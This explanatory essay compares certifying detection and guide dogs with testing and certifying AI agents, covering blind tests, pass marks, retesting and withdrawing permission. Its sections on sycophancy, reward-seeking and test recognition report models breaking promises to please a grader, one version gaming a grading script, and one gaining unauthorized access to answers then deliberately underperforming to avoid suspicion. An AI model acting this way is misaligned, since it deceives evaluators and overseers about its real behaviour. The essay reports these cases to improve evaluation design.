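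One difficulty is that the dog needs its reward promptly, so somebody has to learn quickly whether it was right. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 experiment with explosives dogs, solved this with software. The handler turned her back while the dog searched a row of boxes. An operator watched by video and entered the number of the box where the dog alerted, and a green or red light then showed whether the dog was correct. Neither person knew the answer beforehand, but a correct dog still got its reward almost at once.

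### Models that answer to please

A handler can reveal an expectation to a dog by tightening the leash, and a user can reveal one to a language model by writing "I'm fairly sure this contract is fine" in a request to check the contract. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers may unintentionally cause it by training a model on ratings from people who prefer answers that agree with them.

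Sycophancy can do more damage than the Clever Hans effect. Hans's questioners knew the answers, so their cues led him to the right ones. But someone who asks an AI agent to check a contract usually doesn't know whether it is sound, so an agent that repeats her opinion gives her false confidence instead of the check she asked for.

A model may try to please the user, and during reinforcement learning it may also learn to do what it believes the grader, or scoring system, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect for the same reason that Hans was hard to catch. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that shares the developer's aim.

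Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

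The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in favor of the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents always gave OpenAI's leaders the opposite preference from the grader, so a model that sided with the leaders would have shown the reverse pattern.

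The later model might simply have been more responsive to documents of any kind. To check this, the researchers used documents in which authorities disagreed about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over other authorities as training continued. Their choices changed little when the disagreement was between two other authorities. This makes it more likely that training had increased the model's sensitivity to the grader in particular.

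The result shows that a model's good behavior in training can depend on what it believes the grader wants. In the late version of o3, honesty depended largely on a belief that the grader would reward honesty. The result doesn't show how often AI products behave this way, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

### When the model recognizes the test

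It would have been much easier for Højmark and colleagues to state the grader's preference in the prompt. They chose not to, partly because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. An evaluator who looked only at the code would have concluded that the model cared more about users than about its score.

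The researchers selected these transcripts as examples, so they don't show how common the behavior is. In a separate set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. So in at least some transcripts, the models acted to satisfy the grader without writing any reasoning about it. A model's written reasoning can reveal that it has recognized a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one.

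A model may also perform worse than it can to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

This problem is harder for AI evaluators than for dog trainers. A dog may recognize the field where it is always tested, but that doesn't tell it which suitcase to choose. A model that recognizes a test of honesty may also have worked out which answer the evaluator wants. Hiding the answer from the evaluator is therefore not enough when the model can infer it from the test's design.

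### A blind test for an AI agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to check its suppliers' invoices for fraud. One employee prepares 200 supplier files and uses random numbers to choose 20 for planted frauds. She puts innocent oddities in some of the other 180, such as a new bank account that the supplier has confirmed in writing. She should edit and save all 200 files the same way, or the agent might spot the frauds from the file dates. She keeps the answer list and any scoring program where the agent can't reach them. One version of o3 found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code to satisfy its checks.

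A second employee, who doesn't know which files contain frauds, runs the agent on each file three times in separate sessions. The first request expresses no opinion. In the second, the manager says she suspects the supplier, and in the third, she says she trusts it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| What the manager says | Planted frauds found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 180 |
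|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 16 | 9 |
| She suspects the supplier | 18 | 45 |
| She trusts the supplier | 11 | 4 |

If the company tested only the files with planted frauds, it would conclude that managers should always sound suspicious. The clean files show that the two extra frauds come with 36 extra false accusations. The last row is the most worrying for an auditor, because she most needs the agent to catch dishonest suppliers that the manager trusts.

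The employee should also run the first version several times, because an agent can answer identical requests differently. If its verdict on a file often changes between those runs, a change after the manager gives her opinion is only weak evidence that the opinion caused it.

The opinions in the test must contain no evidence, because the agent should take evidence into account, such as the manager's statement that the supplier's former bookkeeper has confessed. A suspicion without evidence may be a good reason to look harder, but the agent's report should describe what is in the invoices and leave the manager to combine it with what she already believes. If her suspicion also shapes the report, she counts it twice, as an officer does if his dog alerts whenever he has a hunch.

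The agent should give its verdict in a fixed form, such as "fraud", "no fraud" or "cannot tell", and cite the invoice that supports it. A remark that "some irregularities may warrant attention" is as ambiguous as a dog sniffing intensely without sitting, so readers will interpret it as whatever they expected. If the answers still need interpreting, the person or AI model that scores them should not see the manager's opinion or the list of planted frauds until the scores are final.

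The company should save every request and answer. Lit and colleagues had no recording, so they could not tell whether handlers had cued their dogs or misread them. With a complete log, an investigator can see whether the manager's opinion changed the agent's verdict or only how someone read it.

The agent may still recognize the test. The company can make this less likely by mixing the prepared files into the agent's ordinary work, with safeguards to keep accusations from reaching real suppliers. It should also have an auditor check a random sample of real files, including ones the agent passed as clean. If the agent does much better on the prepared files than on the real ones, it may be recognizing the test, or the planted frauds may be too obvious. Either way, the company should rely on the auditor's figures when deciding how much to trust the agent.

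## Certifying the handler and the animal as a team

A blind test shows how a dog and its handler performed on one day, and certification permits them to work based on that result. An examiner certifies that a particular pair meets a standard for a particular job, so a police chief or a court can rely on the certificate without repeating the test. How much they should rely on it depends on who examined the pair, what the test contained, how high the pass mark was and how long ago the pair passed.

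### Guide dogs

The International Guide Dog Federation (IGDF) accredits guide dog schools, which then certify their own dogs and handlers. To accredit a school, the IGDF checks its staff, breeding, training and care of dogs. It reassesses every member school every five years, according to its *IGDF Standards Overview*.

Under the International Guide Dog Federation's 2026 standards, a qualified instructor must assess each dog's work, partly while blindfolded, before the school gives the dog to anyone. To qualify, an instructor must have trained at least six dog-and-client pairs, two of them without supervision. After the assessment, the dog and its new handler train together for at least ten days. At the end, one or more experts evaluate the handler, the dog and how they work together. The school issues an identity card or signed document, which lets the pair into public places where national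 law allows it.

The standards recommend, but do not require, that someone besides the pair's trainer take part in certifying it. Even a second examiner may work for the same school, which has spent a great deal on the dog and wants to place it. The reassessment every five years offers some protection against lenient examiners, though it covers the school rather than each pair.

The standards set no numerical pass mark. They list things the dog must do, such as stop for a vehicle that would cross its path. Taken literally, this means the dog must stop every time, which an examiner can't confirm by watching a few walks. The standards also set no expiry date, and the school offers the pair support for the rest of its working life.

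CEN's *Training and assessment*, a European standard for assistance dogs, also covers dogs that their owners train, with or without supervision. Examining the dog and handler together matters more in these cases, because no accredited school vouches for the dog's training.

### Detection and military dogs

The United States has no single body that certifies detection dogs. The closest thing to a national standard for explosives dogs is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), which grew out of SWGDOG's guidelines. A dog and handler must search rooms, vehicles, and either luggage or parcels, along with at least one other setting. The additional setting can be an odor recognition test, in which the dog picks out explosives from a row of containers. The certification test must use six kinds of real explosive. To pass, the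 pair must find at least 90% of the targets, with a false alert rate of no more than 10%.

The examiner must not be routinely involved in training the pair. The standard recommends, but does not require, that at least one part of the examination be double-blind, so an examiner who knows every answer can still certify a pair.

Most pairs get their certificates from police dog associations, which write their own rules. The United States Police Canine Association (USPCA) uses a points system in its *Governing Rules and Regulations for Certification Explosive Detection Canines*, revised in May 2026. The North American Police Work Dog Association (NAPWDA) lets only its most senior trainers certify pairs, under its *Bylaws and Certification Rules* (2023). IPCA (2025), another certifying body, hides zero to three explosives among 10 to 20 containers, so a pair may face a search with nothing to find.

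| Certificate | What the pair must do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AAFS Standards Board, explosives | Find 90% of targets with at most 10% false alerts | Up to one year |
| USPCA, explosives | Pick out six explosives from 18 cans with at most two false responses, find five of six hidden explosives, and score about 210 of 300 points | Until December 31 of the following year |
| NAPWDA | Reach 91.6% accuracy and pass every phase | One year |
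| IPCA, explosives | Find the targets; any false alert may mean failure | One year |

Karpinsky and colleagues give a figure of 91.6% for NAPWDA and add that the association allows only one miss. One miss in 12 targets gives almost exactly that score. Oklahoma's police training council, CLEET, accepts explosives certificates from five national associations and sets its own minimum at 70%. O*NET OnLine's *Narcotic Detection K-9 Team Test* describes a stricter examination for drug dogs, in which the pair must find everything and give no false indications.

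A higher pass mark does not always mean a harder test, because the number of targets also matters. On the search part of the USPCA test, pairs that miss 30% of explosives would find at least five of the six about 42% of the time. Some of those pairs should still fail, because they must also pass the odor recognition test and earn enough points.

Handlers also know parts of the test in advance. Under the USPCA's rules, three rooms contain two explosives, with no more than one in a room, so a handler who finds one in each of the first two rooms knows that the third has none. The rules also list every distractor the examiner may use in the odor recognition test, including chewing gum, cotton balls and paper clips, so a trainer can teach the dog to ignore exactly those. The National Police Canine Association's *Updated Rule Changes* (2023) bans handlers from recording its certification tests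 from January 2024. Without a recording, an outsider cannot check whether a handler cued the dog.

US military dogs come under their own services' regulations, such as the Air Force rules on handler training. In *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026), one handler described the Defense Department's testing as a "basic run of the mill certification" followed every six months by a more realistic exercise. This is only one person's description, and it gives no pass mark. The two-stage design is still sensible because the basic test checks whether the dog knows the odors, while the exercise checks whether the pair can find them under working conditions.

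### Why examiners certify the pair

Sucher and colleagues surveyed US handlers of explosives dogs, receiving 102 responses, 62 of them complete, and interviewed other handlers during a trial of the AAFS standard. In the interviews, handlers insisted that a dog is not like other equipment. One contrasted his dog with a gun, which fires the same way whoever holds it. He said that when he lent his dog to another handler, it worked, but not at 100%.

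Handlers gave two main reasons. A dog's signals are often subtle and differ from dog to dog, so a handler has to learn what a particular dog does when it detects an odor. The handler also affects the dog. One handler said that a dog can sense its handler's frustration and becomes frustrated too.

These are opinions, and the people who hold them have an interest in being hard to replace. But the case for certifying the pair doesn't depend on an emotional bond, because a find requires the dog to notice the odor and the handler to recognize that it has. Suppose a dog responds to 95% of targets and its handler recognizes 95% of those responses. Together they find about 90% of targets and just pass the AAFS standard. With a new handler who recognizes only 80% of the responses, the same dog finds 76% and fails. DeChant and colleagues' videos, in which dogs lingered at targets that their handlers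 never called, suggest that handlers do miss responses in practice.

Certifying the pair also makes the handler answerable for mistakes. Under the AAFS standard, an examiner may fail a pair because the handler loses control of the dog or lets it leave the search area, even if the dog finds everything.

A certificate does not pass to a new handler. Under the AAFS standard, a certificate covers one handler and one dog, and a handler with two dogs must certify separately with each. The NPCA has the same rule. The Washington State Criminal Justice Training Commission's *Canine Certification Requirements* (2024) make a certificate valid for 24 months, but only while the team stays the same. For guide dogs, the school must match the new person and dog, train them together and evaluate them as a new pair. It may shorten some lessons for an experienced handler, but the ten-day minimum still applies.

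NAPWDA's certificates for police teams also depend on which agency is using the team. This makes sense if the agency supervises the team and decides what the dog searches, because a change of employer can then change the job even when the handler and dog stay together.

### When working teams took the national test

In the survey, 92% of handlers said their job required certification. Only 14% had certified under the AAFS standard, and 44% had never heard of it. The researchers recruited partly through dog associations, so handlers in general may know even less about it.

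Karpinsky and colleagues tried the standard on working explosives teams from police forces, government agencies and private companies. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day met the pass mark. The best found 88% of the targets with 6% false alerts. Only eight teams found 70% or more.

This doesn't show that all 54 teams were unfit for work, because many were doing unfamiliar tasks. Handlers at the first site were not used to searching taped-shut parcels, and their dogs found one of the explosives in such parcels only 5% of the time on the first day, but 67% on the second. Such a large gain from one day's practice suggests that their training had left out something they would need at work, since a bomber would presumably seal the parcel. Several of the required explosives are also expensive or hard to obtain, so some dogs had rarely smelled them.

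The trial also compared the standard's tests with more realistic searches. The eight best teams found an average of 79% of targets in the standard tests and 86% in the realistic ones, while the 15 worst found 25% and 29%. These results are encouraging for the standard, but both kinds of search took place at the same sites over the same two days, with explosives from the same set, so a dog that had never learned one of those explosives would do badly in both. Following certified teams for a year and testing them without warning where they normally work would provide better evidence.

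### *Florida v. Harris*

Courts have to decide how much a certificate proves. In 2006, a Florida deputy named William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its license plate had expired. His dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, and this time Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing.

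Aldo had earned a one-year certificate in 2004, before he began working with Wheetley, and it had expired by the first stop. Either fact would have made it invalid under a rule like the AAFS standard's. But Wheetley and Aldo had taken a 40-hour course together and trained for about four hours a week, with good results.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the state had not shown Aldo to be reliable. The court wanted to see, among other things, how often officers had found nothing after Aldo alerted in the field. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

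The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). If a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in controlled conditions, a court may presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless the defendant offers contrary evidence. A court may presume the same about an uncertified dog that recently passed a training program that included testing. The defendant may still argue that the test was too easy or that the handler cued the dog.

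The Court thought field records could mislead in two ways. Officers rarely search a car when the dog does not alert, so the records miss most of the dog's failures to detect drugs. And when a dog alerts to a car that has no drugs in it, the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A controlled test reduces both problems because the examiner knows whether drugs are present.

The Court was right that field records cannot show how many targets a dog misses. They are much more useful for showing how often an alert leads to drugs, which is close to what a judge needs to know before approving a search. The point about leftover odor is also weaker than it looks, because an alert to yesterday's drugs is a poor reason to expect drugs in the car today, even if the dog identified the odor correctly.

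The AAFS standard treats field records similarly and may bias them. It lets an organization count confirmed finds toward a team's capability but forbids it to count unconfirmed alerts when judging proficiency. A team with ten finds and 90 unconfirmed alerts would then get the same credit as a team with ten finds and no unconfirmed alerts. The standard does require handlers to document every alert on deployment, so an agency could calculate the share that led to a find and treat it as a lower limit on accuracy.

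The AAFS Standards Board is more cautious about drug dogs. Its draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has validated the training programs it describes. Under the draft, an alert may help justify a search but is not enough on its own to charge someone.

### What a pass mark means at work

Suppose a pair performs exactly at the AAFS pass mark, finding 90% of targets and giving a false alert in 10% of blank searches. It does 1,000 searches, 5% of which contain a target.

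| | Target present | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts, or about 32%, are correct. The pair is performing as well as its certificate stated, but blank searches are so much more common than searches with targets that false alerts on 10% of the blank ones outnumber correct alerts on 90% of the others. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since 855 of the 860 places without one are clear.

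If the same pair worked where 30% of searches had a target, as in the earlier example of an officer with a good reason for suspicion, about 79% of its alerts would be right. If one search in 10,000 contained a bomb, only about one alert in 1,100 would be right. A court that sees only the pair's certificate cannot tell which situation it is dealing with. The Supreme Court requires a "fair probability" before a search and has declined to put a number on it, but 79% and 32% are different enough that a judge ought to ask which applies.

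The calculation also depends on whether the false alert rate is per item or per search. Karpinsky and colleagues divided false alerts by the number of blank containers and distractors. At 10% per item, a pair that checks ten harmless suitcases would call at least one false alert 65% of the time.

The acceptable rate of false alerts depends on the job. Dunham's (2019) presentation on designing certification tests notes that a missed bomb may kill many people, while a false alert means isolating a bag and perhaps delaying a flight. An explosives test should therefore be stricter about misses than about false alerts. Dunham's example allows a 5% miss rate and a 10% false alert rate, whereas the AAFS standard allows 10% for both.

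### How many trials are enough

In Dunham's example, a dog can pass with one miss and two false alerts. The test needs at least 20 targets for one miss to be no more than 5% of them, and at least 20 blanks for two false alerts to be no more than 10% of them. Twenty targets is far more than the six explosives hidden in the USPCA's searches.

Even a test with 20 targets leaves a lot of doubt about a pair's miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding n targets in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit on m, which is about 14% for 20 targets. A pair that finds all 20 could still miss about one target in seven at work. If it misses one of the 20, as Dunham's example allows, the limit rises to about 22%.

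Certification can weed out bad pairs, but it can't show that a pair almost never fails, because that would take too many trials. After a perfect score on a large number of trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, a pair would have to find about 30,000 targets without a miss. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

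### What to certify in an AI agent

For an AI agent, the counterpart of the dog-and-handler team has five parts. One example is an agent that runs a company's payroll.

| Part | In the payroll example | A change that could alter the results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A particular version of a language model | The developer releases an update |
| Instructions | Pay only approved timesheets | A manager adds "do not hold up urgent payments" |
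| Tools | The staff database and the bank's software | The bank starts sending payments at once instead of overnight |
| Permissions | Payments of up to $5,000 | The limit rises to $50,000 |
| Supervising person | An accountant who checks each payment | A busy colleague takes over and approves payments in batches |

A test of the model alone covers only the first row. Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong. If the accountant catches 90% of the errors, 0.2% of payments go out wrong. If her colleague catches 30%, 1.4% go out wrong, which is seven times as many with the same software.

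Certifying every combination separately would soon become impractical. A company with three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and 20 supervisors has 1,200 combinations before it considers permissions. A dog handler has to learn the habits of one dog, but every copy of an agent with the same setup has the same habits, so the company could probably test its supervisors on one fixed set of the agent's work, including planted errors. It should still test some supervisors with the live agent, because an agent may slant its answers toward what a particular person seems to want.

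### Schemes for AI agents in 2026

Existing schemes cover parts of this team. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, auditors certify that an organization has a sound system for managing its use of AI, with clear responsibilities and regular risk assessments. This resembles the accreditation of guide dog schools. Certification helps a buyer assess a supplier, but it is weak evidence that a particular agent will pay the right people, just as a well-run school can produce a dog that fails to notice a car.

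AIUC-1, a standard the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to certifying a working team because it applies to agents themselves. It combines an audit of safeguards with technical tests. The certificate lasts a year, and the tests are repeated every quarter. The company also arranges insurance for AI agents. This gives it a reason to want accurate tests, because failures cost insurers money, but also a reason to want many certified customers.

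In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers topics such as security and how agents prove their identity to other systems. It may lead to tests that certifiers can use, but it does not certify agents. None of these schemes certifies a named supervisor and a particular agent as a team, as detection-dog certificates do for a handler and dog.

Outside reviewers such as METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also examine AI developers' own claims about safety. Their reviews are expert opinions that do not bind the developer, so they are weaker than a certificate that an examiner can refuse to grant.

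Whether a safety finding applies to another case depends on the reason for it. If an examiner finds a dog safe because it is too small to hurt anyone, that finding does not apply to a bigger dog with the same training. Likewise, METR's agreement gives little assurance about a more capable model, even if Anthropic keeps the same safeguards.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. An examiner in that position can report finding no serious problem but can't say how strong that evidence is. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

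A certificate for agents would therefore need both an examiner with access to those records and a standard, set in advance, that a developer can fail.

### Testing an agent 30,000 times

Examiners can test an agent far more often than a dog. If each trial takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent can finish 30,000 trials in 50 hours. The results also apply to every identical copy, whereas testing one dog reveals little about its littermates. A certifier could therefore demand much stronger evidence for an agent than for a dog, and should do so before the agent takes on work in which one error in 1,000 would be serious.

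The calculation requires trials that are independent and resemble the real work. If the examiner makes 30,000 payroll files by changing the names in 30 originals, the test may contain only 30 different problems. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates above about 10% on new kinds of file. It would be even weaker evidence of how the agent handles fraud, because fraudsters look for the file that fools it rather than sending typical ones.

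The supervisor is harder to test. If checking a payment takes her one minute, 30,000 trials would take 500 hours, and she would probably be less alert by the end than on an ordinary morning. A company could give 100 supervisors 300 trials each, but the result would be an average, which could hide one supervisor who approves everything. When an agent's safety depends on a person catching its mistakes, the evidence about the team therefore can't be much better than the evidence about that person.

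## Renewing, widening and withdrawing permission to work

A team may stop deserving its certificate within a year. The handler may stop practicing, and the places where the team works may change. Even a healthy, well-trained dog can get worse because its job gives it little to find. Whoever granted the permission has to decide when to retest the team and what should widen or end the permission.

### Dogs that stop searching

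Explosives dogs usually have plenty to find in training and almost nothing to find at work. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues (2023) reproduced this difference with 18 shelter dogs and two nearly identical rooms. In each room, a machine released odors through three ports. The dogs learned to alert by holding their noses for four seconds in a port that smelled of smokeless powder, and they got food for each correct alert.

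At first, 90% of the trials in each room included the powder, and the dogs responded correctly more than 90% of the time in both. The researchers then cut that share to 10% in one room for five daily sessions of 40 trials.

| | Room with targets in 90% of trials | Room with targets in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 93% | 33% |
| Targets found | 94% | 47% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 3% | 53% |
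| Alerts when the dog sniffed the target | 98% | 98% |

The last row shows that the dogs still recognized the powder. They missed it because they had largely stopped looking. All of them had recovered by the first session after the targets returned, four of them earlier.

This is a problem for certification because the same dogs in the same week would have passed a test in one room and failed it in the other. Most certification tests contain many targets, like the room where the dogs did well.

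*Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* (Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar decline. As Aviles-Rosa and colleagues describe the experiment, one group of dogs searched an area 36 times without finding anything. When the researchers then hid explosives there, half of the dogs missed them. The group needed six searches with explosives before it did as well as dogs that had been finding targets all along.

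Experienced dogs seem to fail differently when targets are rare. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules* (2023), DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues tested 23 certified explosives dogs with their usual handlers. When only two of 20 searches contained a target, the teams were right about 67% of the time, and most of their errors were false alerts. The dogs kept searching, perhaps because their handlers sent them back to boxes they had skipped. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the dogs had just warmed up on searches that all contained a target.

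### What maintenance training should contain

Standards bodies such as SWGDOG expect handlers to keep practicing between tests, but practice can make the problem worse if every session is full of targets. DeChant and colleagues cite a survey of 38 professional handlers in which 75% ran no more than one blank search (a search with no target present) per training session.

The researchers tested the obvious remedy on the 23 certified dogs. Over three days of training, they gradually reduced the share of searches containing targets from 90% to 20% or 30% for 12 dogs, and kept it at 90% for the other 11. When targets then became rare again, the first group was right 92% of the time and the second 82%. Both groups had improved, so some of the gain probably came from getting used to the equipment.

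In a laboratory version with the shelter dogs, the gap was much larger, 91% to 60%. However, one of the nine dogs that trained with rarer targets stopped performing in both rooms, and the 91% excludes that dog.

Giving the dogs food regardless of what they did worked less well. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* (2023), the same team did this after about two-thirds of trials. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and false alerts tended to increase. This is unsurprising, because a dog that gets food anyway has little reason to search carefully.

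Planting something for the dogs to find is more promising. In the experiment by Porritt and colleagues, dogs that regularly found a harmless vanilla odor in their work area were later better at finding explosives there. Handlers often cannot plant real explosives, and Angle and Waggoner (2017), in *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, describe sensitive sites that forbid them. *Calibrating canines* proposes a standard harmless odor for this purpose. A dog that finds this odor is still searching, but it may no longer recognize every explosive on its list, so the team also needs to practice with real explosives elsewhere.

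Maintenance training can also create new faults. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026), trainers taught dogs to sniff along the seams of parcels instead of skimming over the top. The dogs searched much more thoroughly but gave more false alerts. A supervisor who recorded only the finds would have missed the increase in false alerts, so a team that retrains to fix one weakness should repeat the whole test.

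### When guide dogs go back

Guide dog schools watch for decline through follow-up visits. The International Guide Dog Federation advises schools to make every effort to send qualified staff in person when a team's safety is in doubt. It also suggests checking that applicants travel enough for a dog to keep guiding safely. Each school must have a policy for withdrawing dogs that are unsuitable for the work or whose welfare is suffering. The federation expects schools to withdraw a dog's guide dog status over welfare concerns even when they no longer own the dog.

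Lloyd, Budge and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, asked 50 people about their 118 partnerships with guide dogs. Forty-three of the dogs had gone back to the school before retirement age.

| Main reason for the return | Dogs |
|---|---|
| Behavior at work, such as distraction by other dogs | 17 |
| Behavior at home or in company | 9 |
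| Poor health | 14 |
| The handler's circumstances | 3 |

The 43 dogs are 36% of the total, but the final share will probably be higher. Another 39 dogs were still working, and their handlers were considering returning five of them. The handlers also supplied the reasons, and they may have noticed the dogs' faults more readily than their own. Of 20 dogs in the sample that an earlier handler had returned, 15 eventually succeeded with another handler. This is some evidence that a failed partnership does not always mean a bad dog, although schools presumably offered a second handler only the more promising dogs.

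Dogs that handlers returned as a poor match had worked for about 13 months on average, but the most common time was three months. An annual test would come too late for many of these pairs, so a school should check most often at the start.

It also can't rely on complaints. Handlers kept eight dogs they considered poor matches, in some cases because they had become attached. One handler had never had another dog to compare his with. A company that waits for employees to complain about an AI agent could have the same trouble, especially if the agent is pleasant to use and its mistakes are hard to see.

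### Loosening supervision by counting patients

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months from the launch and states that it is not an endorsement.

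This order is sensible because the physician can stop early mistakes before they reach a patient. But the thresholds are numbers of patients rather than error rates. The agreement incorporates the company's safety protocol, which may also set a limit on errors. Without such a limit, an AI whose prescriptions the physician kept correcting would still move to lighter supervision after its hundredth patient.

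A better rule would let the AI advance only if the physician corrected no more than two of the first 100 prescriptions. An AI that got 1% wrong would pass about 92% of the time, and one that got 5% wrong about 12% of the time. This assumes the physician notices the errors. If the AI failed to ask about an allergy, the physician reading its notes might not know about the allergy either, so the company should also follow up with some patients.

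Even 500 prescriptions without a correction would rule out only error rates above about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the AI chose it wrongly.

The size of the weekly sample matters too. If an update makes the AI start getting 2% of prescriptions wrong, a physician who checks 20 a week has only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in any week, and would take about three weeks on average to see the first.

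### Withdrawing one kind of work

On November 11, 2026, California narrowed Waymo's permission to operate driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety." Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that there had been repeated incidents of this kind, and that a video showed one car trying to pass a police traffic break.

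The cars could still carry passengers on city streets. The ban will last until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, so the pause covered all five areas listed in Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

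The ban was reportedly based on particular incidents rather than a measured error rate. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers do.

The ban was still reasonable, because an average over all the cars' driving is weak evidence of how they handle a closed freeway lane. Calculating an error rate for closures would require counts of how many the cars had met and how many they had entered. Regulators can't always wait for that data when road workers are in danger.

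The incidents were also stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than a few bad dogs would be about a police force's other dogs. The force can withdraw the one dog that ignores a barrier, but Waymo's cars presumably share most of their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them.

Measured error rates are more useful for deciding when to lift the ban. Showing that the cars enter fewer than one in 100 closures would take about 300 varied closures without an incursion, as with guide dogs and staged vehicles. The state might reasonably ask for many more, since a large fleet will meet closures every day.

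### What should end an agent's permission

An AI agent's permission to work probably needs an expiry date less than a dog's does. A dog can lose interest after a few dozen empty searches, but if the developer leaves the model unchanged, an agent does not learn from a thousand honest invoices unless it keeps notes that affect its later work. An expiry date is still useful because the work changes, for example when fraudsters find new tricks. Changes to the agent, its job or the people around it are usually better reasons to retest it than the passage of time. For an agent that runs a payroll, the rules might be as follows.

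| Event | Effect on the agent's permission |
|---|---|
| New model version | Ends until the new version passes the full test |
| New tool | Excludes the tool until the agent passes tests with it, including a sample of its old work |
| New supervisor | Continues, with a second person checking the supervisor's approvals at first |
| New kind of task, such as paying contractors | Covers only the old tasks; a person approves every contractor payment at first |
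| Serious error | Ends for that kind of task, for every copy of the agent, until someone finds the cause and tests the fix |

A new model version needs the full test even if the developer describes it as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, was worse than earlier versions at telling risky protein requests from safe ones. The deployer needs to know when the model changes, and should choose a service that allows it to keep using the old version while testing the new one.

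The evidence from dogs supports retesting after a change of supervisor or task. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, found that detection dogs were more accurate with a familiar handler than with an unfamiliar one. A change of supervisor may not affect an AI agent's performance, but the new supervisor has not yet learned which of its mistakes to look for. Even working explosives dogs did badly at first on the new task of searching sealed parcels.

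The company should define a serious error before the agent starts work, because managers who depend on the agent will later be tempted to call any error minor. The definition should include near misses, such as a payment of $300,000 instead of $3,000 that the bank happened to block, so that the company also learns from errors that caused no loss.

### Planting test cases in real work

An agent's ordinary record contains little evidence about rare problems. Suppose an agent checks 2,000 invoices a month and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. About two invoices a month will be fraudulent, and the company may never hear about the ones the agent misses. If an auditor plants 20 realistic frauds each month, she will have 240 known cases after a year. If the agent misses 12 of them, its measured miss rate is 5%, and its true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%.

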